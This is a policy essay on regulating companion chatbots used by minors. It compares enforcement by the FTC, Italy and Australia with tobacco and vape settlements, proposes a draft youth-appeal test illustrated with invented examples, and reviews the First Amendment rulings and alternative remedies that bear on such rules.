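In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state, but left the allegations about underage users unproven. The measures apply only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry. Both companies have an obvious interest in such rules, but the rules would also make users less likely to switch to services with weaker protections.

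### The FTC, Italy and Australia

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The agency asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, measure harm and enforce their age limits. It used a power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Such studies can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. The answers could still fill a large gap in the evidence, because the companies hold records of minors' and adults' use that outside researchers lack.

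In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that the app stores rated Replika 17+, while the company's terms barred only children under 13 and required parental permission for users under 18. The sign-up process asked for a name, an email address and a gender but not an age, and the app did not block users who said they were minors.

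In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and that in 2023 it had no age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the checks Luka added later were still deficient. The adults-only claim counted against the company because it showed that Luka had recognised the risk and done nothing about it. But the authority was enforcing data protection law, and its decision did not depend on whether Replika's avatar or friendly manner attracted minors.

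In October 2025, Australia's eSafety regulator sent legal notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they were protecting children from sexual conversations and from encouragement of self-harm. Companies that failed to answer faced fines of up to A$825,000 a day. The regulator did not accuse the companies of a breach in the notices.

#### xAI's animated companions

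xAI added animated companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. One was Ani, a flirtatious young woman drawn in anime style, and another was Rudi, a cartoon red panda who told stories. Apple's store rated the Grok app 12+ at the time. Rudi would fail the cigarette settlement's cartoon ban at a glance, and Ani resembles the anime characters that minors on Character.AI's Discord server named as favourites.

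The FTC's inquiry covers xAI but includes no allegation about either character. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI in 2026 demanded that it stop Grok from producing sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. That problem is more serious, and it doesn't depend on whether the product attracts minors.

### Remedies compared with cigarettes and vapes

| Company | Money | Limits on what attracts minors |
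|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers, 1998 | About $206 billion over 25 years | No cartoons and no targeting of minors |
| Juul, 2022–23 | About $900 million | No cartoons, young models or unauthorised flavours |
| Replika's maker, 2025 | €5 million | None on the avatar or personality |
| Character.AI, 2025–26 | Private settlements with parents | The company's own voluntary limits |
| Meta, 2026 | $18 billion | Stronger child-safety measures |

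Meta's payment is about 20 times Juul's, but a company that makes only companion chatbots could never pay a comparable sum. The two winning bids for Character.AI's assets total about $52 million, roughly an eighth of Juul's first multistate settlement, and the company's other creditors also have claims on that money. With small companies, a state will get more from a binding order on design than from a penalty, if the order also binds whoever buys the app.

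The cigarette settlement covered most of the industry, which made it harder for a company to gain customers by ignoring the limits. It also raised cigarette prices, which probably reduced youth smoking more than the cartoon ban did. Instagram and the basic version of ChatGPT are free, so a large payment by Meta or OpenAI wouldn't make either one more expensive for a 14-year-old.

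## Should chatbots be judged by their appeal to minors?

Washington's chatbot law comes closest to a youth-appeal test, but its phrase "directed to minors" leaves courts to decide how to weigh evidence such as a cartoon fox character, a marketing plan, and a large number of teenage users. Regulators and companies would both need a more exact standard.

### A draft test

The draft below counts minors first and then considers the chatbot's design, because intent is hard to prove and careful people disagree about cartoons. Its numbers are illustrative.

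1. The test covers every chatbot that its maker offers to the public as adults-only and that has at least 100,000 monthly users.
2. Each year an outside surveyor, chosen by a public agency and paid by the maker, estimates what share of the users are under 18. If the share is 5% or more, the surveyor shows samples of minors and adults the product with and without its most prominent features, and records how many want to try it.
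3. The agency publishes the results, hears the maker's reply and decides whether the product has crossed the line. The maker can appeal to a court.
4. A maker over the line must either put an effective age check on the product or change the features that attracted minors in the comparison. If minors still make up 5% of users six months later, it must do both.

The test's first clause avoids having to define a companion chatbot. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found no meaningful policy distinction between products sold as companions and other chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features. An adults-only claim is easier to identify than a companion chatbot. A maker could escape the test by dropping the claim, but it would then be openly admitting minors and would have to meet the rules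 that protect them.

Teenagers aged 13 to 17 are about 7% of Americans aged 13 and over. If they make up 5% of an app's users, a teenager is roughly 70% as likely as an adult to use it, which is hard to reconcile with an adults-only claim.

COPPA gives companies an incentive to stay ignorant of their audience, and using an outside surveyor removes that incentive. The comparison in the second clause would also provide answers from teenagers themselves, which the dispute over "Ladbucks" lacked.

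### Three products

Mochi, the invented app with the talking fox, has a million monthly users, of whom 200,000 are minors, four times the limit. Suppose the surveyor shows its app store page to 400 minors and 400 adults, replacing the fox with a plain logo for half of each group. Among the minors, 40% of those who see the fox want to try the app, compared with 20% of those who see the logo. The margin of error on that 20-point gap is about nine points. The adults answer in the same proportions because they like the fox just as much.

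The fox therefore doubles the number of both minors and adults who want Mochi. If people behaved as they answered, removing it would leave 100,000 minors among 500,000 users, still 20%. The maker can pass only with an age check. With the error rates in the earlier example, that would leave 20,000 minors, or 2.6% of users, even if the maker kept the fox.

The second product is a general chatbot that makes jokes, uses emoji and gives its users nicknames. It accepts people aged 13 and over, and 15% of its users are teenagers. The test doesn't cover it, because its maker never claimed to exclude teenagers.

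The third example is an 18+ chatbot that writes sexual stories on request and has a plain grey text box, with no name or avatar. Of its 400,000 users, 24,000 (6%) are minors. A panel looking for cartoons would approve it. The count shows that it attracts minors, but the comparison doesn't turn up a feature to remove because the writing itself attracts them, so the maker has to check ages. If the same chatbot only drafted letters to the tax office, minors would probably be well under 1% of its users, and the survey would end there.

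| Product | Minors among users | Effect of the design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mochi, 18+, cartoon fox | 20% | Attracts minors and adults equally | Age check; the fox can stay |
| Playful general chatbot, 13+ | 15% | Not tested | Outside the test |
| Plain 18+ chatbot, sexual stories | 6% | No feature to change | Age check |

### What a design rule adds

In New York and California, a 15-year-old who never attempts an age check keeps the protections for minors, but one who passes as 25 loses nearly all of them. A change to the chatbot's design affects both teenagers. If Mochi's maker dropped the fox as well as checking ages, about 10,000 minors would get in instead of 20,000. The reduction is larger where the check is weak. Under California's phone signal, 60,000 minors would get in with the fox and perhaps 30,000 without it.

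The draft gives Mochi's maker no reason to do this, because the age check alone brings it under 5%. A legislature that wanted the extra protection would have to require both measures from the start, which would also take the fox away from adults.

Proposals that borrow from public health law support judging a product by its effects instead of its maker's stated purpose. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. For companion chatbots, Bernstein would replace that rule with one based on their actual effect on health. An adults-only claim is also a statement of purpose, and regulators could check it by counting how many users are minors.

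Bernstein also argues that a company that makes its chatbot less engaging loses users to rivals that don't, which discourages companies from acting alone. A rule that binds all of them would remove this disadvantage. Character.AI's bankruptcy is some evidence for this, since the company had closed open-ended chat to minors while its competitors kept theirs open, but the bankruptcy had other causes.

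The health argument for treating chatbots like cigarettes is weaker. Bernstein cites the Surgeon General's comparison of poor social connection with smoking 15 cigarettes a day. But that comparison is about loneliness, and only early studies link chatbots to loneliness. One of them found some benefits from moderate use and harm from heavy use.

### Objections and replies

Adults like warm chatbots and fictional characters too. ITIF cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred flattering AI models even when the advice was bad. A rule that removed warmth would take away something adults have chosen. The draft therefore lets a maker keep an attractive feature behind an age check, much as the FDA let Glas sell mango pods with a lock. Adults who can't prove their age, or don't want to, would still lose access to the feature.

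Chatbots can also help minors. ITIF notes that more than half of rural America is short of mental health professionals, and that a child's attachment to a fictional character can be a safe way to try out parts of their personality. But the draft covers only products whose makers say minors should not use them. A company that thinks its app helps 16-year-olds can admit them and build a version for them. Small companies may find that too expensive, and some teenagers would then lose a chatbot that helped them.

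Minors may move to apps that ignore the rule, as young vapers moved to disposables. Bernstein proposes acting through app stores and payment companies, which can cut off foreign apps that American regulators can't reach. This would not stop a teenager from using a website or running a free model on a laptop. Where teenagers go matters as much as whether they move. Some young adults who gave up flavoured vapes seem to have turned to cigarettes, which are worse, but a 14-year-old who leaves Mochi for ChatGPT for Teens has moved to a product with more protections.

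The objection that youth appeal is too vague to enforce applies more to a panel's opinion than to a count of underage users. But underage users of small products are hard to count. If 1% of teenagers in a survey the size of Pew's, with 1,458 respondents, say they use an app, that is about 15 people, and the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. The surveyor could sample the app's own accounts instead, but minors who lied about their age to open an account have good reason not to reply. A test based on counts would work best on the few products with millions of users, and small companion apps might escape it.

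ITIF rejects the comparison with tobacco and alcohol because chatbots differ from one another and the research doesn't show harm on a similar scale. JCOTS agrees there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It still recommends legislation because, with social media, companies' voluntary promises did little about the harms and a lack of public data delayed action. Since the evidence is weak, legislatures have good reason to prefer remedies they can reverse, such as an age check or a change to one feature, over a ban on the product.

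Even ITIF accepts part of the case against attractive features. It wants lawmakers to discourage the misuse of characters that children love, mainly by helping copyright owners enforce their rights. It also says that loot boxes and daily login rewards exploit children's inability to recognize manipulation, though it would rely on parental controls to address this.

### Why general chatbots need a different question

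If a company allows 14-year-olds to use its chatbot, the chatbot's appeal to them is not a fault. A joke that keeps a pupil working through an algebra problem is a good feature, and penalising it would push the company towards a duller product for the same children. The chatbot should be judged by whether the version teenagers get suits their age.

A regulator can test a chatbot's protections for minors more directly than its appeal to them, without having to judge whether features such as emoji are childish. It can send the same messages from accounts registered to different ages and compare the answers, and check whether memory, notifications and romantic talk are off where they should be. It can also measure how many teenage users the company has mistakenly put in the adult version.

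ITIF and JCOTS disagree about how far to separate general-purpose products from companion chatbots. ITIF objects that broad definitions in chatbot bills would cover Apple's Siri and Amazon's Echo, which were not designed as companions. JCOTS in effect replies that a general chatbot can cause the same emotional harm as a dedicated companion. Both points can be true. A teenager may need the same protections on either product, but whether the company should be keeping that teenager out depends on its adults-only claim.

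Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. If he won, ChatGPT would become an adults-only product and would almost certainly fail a 5% limit immediately. OpenAI would have to check the age of everyone who asked ChatGPT a question.

### What American courts allow

The First Amendment protects advertising, fiction and games, and a youth-appeal test for chatbots affects all three. In *Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted that Massachusetts had a strong interest in preventing underage tobacco use. But it found the state's ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground too broad. The ban would have covered about 90% of the land in the three largest cities, and adults had an interest in truthful information about a legal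 product. The Court also rejected a ban on advertisements lower than five feet from the floor in shops near schools, noting that shorter children could look up. It upheld a rule that customers must ask a salesperson for tobacco, because that rule regulated the sale rather than the message.

Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association (2011) is a greater obstacle. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are speech like books and films and that a state can't create a new category of speech to keep from children. The ban therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. California's studies showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression, and its main expert had found similar effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. There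 is even less evidence that a chatbot character such as a talking fox harms 15-year-olds.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages, applying a more lenient standard than strict scrutiny. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see material that is obscene for them, and that the law burdened adults only incidentally. The ruling fits a chatbot that writes sexual stories, but it is much less clear whether it fits a companion chatbot that has a cartoon face and avoids sexual content.

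#### Courts disagree about age rules beyond pornography

In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-verification law for social media while a challenge to the law continued. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court sided with Ohio over a law that restricts minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who write for the technology site Techdirt, see the Ohio ruling as extending the reasoning of the pornography case to ordinary speech.

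Other judges have blocked such laws. *Court Hits Pause on Virginia's Social Media Restrictions for Minors* (Bissell) describes a February 2026 order that blocked limits on children's access. A federal judge also found a Texas law on app stores probably unconstitutional shortly before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed. In the opinion, published on FindLaw, the judge compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door.

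Laws aimed at features also have a mixed record. In December 2025 a judge blocked an Arkansas law against designs and features that social media companies know can cause harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025). The judge found that the law, which is close to a general ban on harmful design, prohibited too much protected speech.

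#### The two Bonta rulings

The two most useful rulings for drafting a youth-appeal test come from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both arose from lawsuits by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) concerns California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which resembles the UK's Children's Code. The California code applies to services "likely to be accessed by children", and a service qualifies if it meets any one of six indicators. Two of them concern the number of children in the audience. Another is design elements "known to be of interest to children", such as games, cartoons, music and celebrities.

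NetChoice argued that this definition regulated speech by its content and therefore made the whole law invalid. The court disagreed, because a company can learn how many children use its service from data it receives, without judging anything it publishes. The cartoon indicator might require reviewing content, and the court left open whether that made the indicator unconstitutional. The court lifted the block on the whole law because NetChoice had not shown how the definition worked across every kind of business, including ride-sharing and payment apps. A single company could still challenge the law as it applies to its own service.

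The court also lifted the block on a rule requiring businesses to either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. It noted that a company that chose not to estimate ages could still publish whatever it liked.

Two other provisions failed because they were vague. The code barred companies from using children's data, or manipulative designs, in ways "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being. The judges thought that a business couldn't tell whether this covered "sleep loss, distraction, or hurt feelings", and that harm to one child among millions might break the rule. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned after the ruling that the code might stay unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to a pause during an earlier round of the case.

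In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the phrase "addictive feed" in a different California law was clear enough, but that a default setting on like counts was probably unconstitutional. A streak is also a number on a screen, so a law against displaying streaks might fail too. A law against the rewards attached to streaks would have a better chance.

Tech Policy Press' *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* treats the rulings as guidance for legislators but cautions that they don't guarantee success. For a youth-appeal test, the guidance would be to measure a chatbot's audience instead of judging its artwork, specify which features are prohibited, and measure effects on minors as a group.

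#### Is a chatbot's output speech?

If a chatbot's output isn't speech, a state can regulate it as freely as it regulates a car's brakes. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to video game characters, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025).

The Tech Justice Law Project, which was on the plaintiff's side, argues that chatbot output lacks the human intention that expression requires. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis cursory. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. Another argument, which doesn't depend on whether a machine can speak, is that users have a right to receive information. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier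 in Debate Over Online Speech* reports a warning that without such protection, a government could dictate a chatbot's answers on gender or marriage.

Bernstein thinks public health rules can survive because courts have so far declined to protect chatbot output. This argument relies heavily on one preliminary ruling, Conway's. The question was still open in October 2026, when a widow suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University argued that the First Amendment did not shield the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

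Even a final ruling that chatbot output is not speech would do little to protect a youth-appeal test from a free-speech challenge, because what minors see before their first chat is human expression. An artist drew Mochi's fox, a copywriter wrote the app store page, and users wrote the character descriptions on Character.AI. The ruling would do far more to protect feature rules, which mostly govern the chatbot's replies.

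#### The version likeliest to survive

| Version | Nearest ruling | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| An adult app must drop its cartoon characters | *Brown* | Poor |
| No advertising with youth appeal | *Lorillard* | Fair, if the limit is narrow |
| Age check for sexual chat | *Free Speech Coalition* | Good |
| Age check for every companion app | Courts disagree | Uncertain |
| Count of minors, then an age check or listed protections for all users | Ninth Circuit, 2026 | Fairly good |

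The last version requires a change to the draft's fourth clause. A maker over the limit would have to either check ages or give every user a short list of protections, such as no push notifications, no rewards for daily use and no memory between conversations. The state would not dictate the maker's artwork, so Mochi could keep its fox, which is a drawback for anyone who thinks the fox is the problem. States can still get rid of cartoons through settlements, as they did with cigarettes.

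Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, announced a suit on 13 November against the state's warning labels for social media, which NetChoice calls forced speech. A judge had blocked a similar Colorado requirement a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). NetChoice is also fighting New York's SAFE for Kids Act on similar grounds, according to Dickerson (2026) in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*. These suits concern social media, but New York's chatbot law is open to the same arguments because its bans on "flattery" and "personal opinions" single out kinds of statement. ITIF already objects that one user may hear politeness where another hears sycophancy.

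### Alternatives to a youth-appeal test

#### Approval before release

Under Bernstein's proposal, a company would have to show before launch that its companion chatbot has working guardrails, doesn't foster excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. For chatbots already on sale, a regulator could order a recall, in practice a software update that disables the harmful feature. Bernstein points out that a refusal need not be final. The FDA sends back over a third of drug applications with a list of deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually win approval.

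Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the company, and it applies before a child is hurt. But a trial to test whether a chatbot displaces friendships might take a year, and the company may have replaced the underlying model by then. The FDA's experience with vapes is also discouraging, since most student vapers in 2025 used a brand it had never authorised. If chatbot output counts as speech, requiring a licence before publication also raises the most serious kind of free speech objection.

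Approval makes most sense for chatbots that offer treatment, because the FDA can test their health claims. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* summarises an article by Carolyn Wheeler, who wants the FDA to regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices, with standards for safety and effectiveness.

#### Liability

Courts can also make companies pay for the harm they cause. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, whose work is also described in The Regulatory Review, proposes applying product liability to AI software so that users could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects Florida's suit against OpenAI to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show legislators which behaviour they might prohibit. States also have experienced lawyers to help them. The firm representing Kentucky against Character.AI played a leading part in the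 litigation over opioids and social media addiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

Courts can impose liability without defining youth appeal, including for harms that no legislator foresaw. But liability comes after the injury, and it is poorly suited to small losses spread over many children, such as an hour's sleep a night. Settlements keep the facts from a jury, and the threat of a lawsuit gives a companion app company with few assets little reason to redesign its product.

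#### Feature rules for everyone

A legislature could ban some features for users of all ages. JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well as minors, and recommends limiting extreme harms for everyone while letting users adjust other settings. A universal rule needs no age check, protects the 15-year-old who passes as 25, and removes any reason to lie about age.

How much adults would lose from a ban depends on the feature. Many use companion chatbots for warmth, so a ban on affection would remove their reason for using them. A ban on emotional appeals to departing users would take away little that adults want, since most of those who stayed to chat in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment kept repeating that they were leaving. Reminders in which a character says it misses the user and rewards for unbroken daily use are also good candidates for a rule covering users of all ages.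 Because the appeals and reminders are words, a court that treated chatbot output as speech might still strike down a ban on them, but a ban on the daily rewards should be easier to defend.
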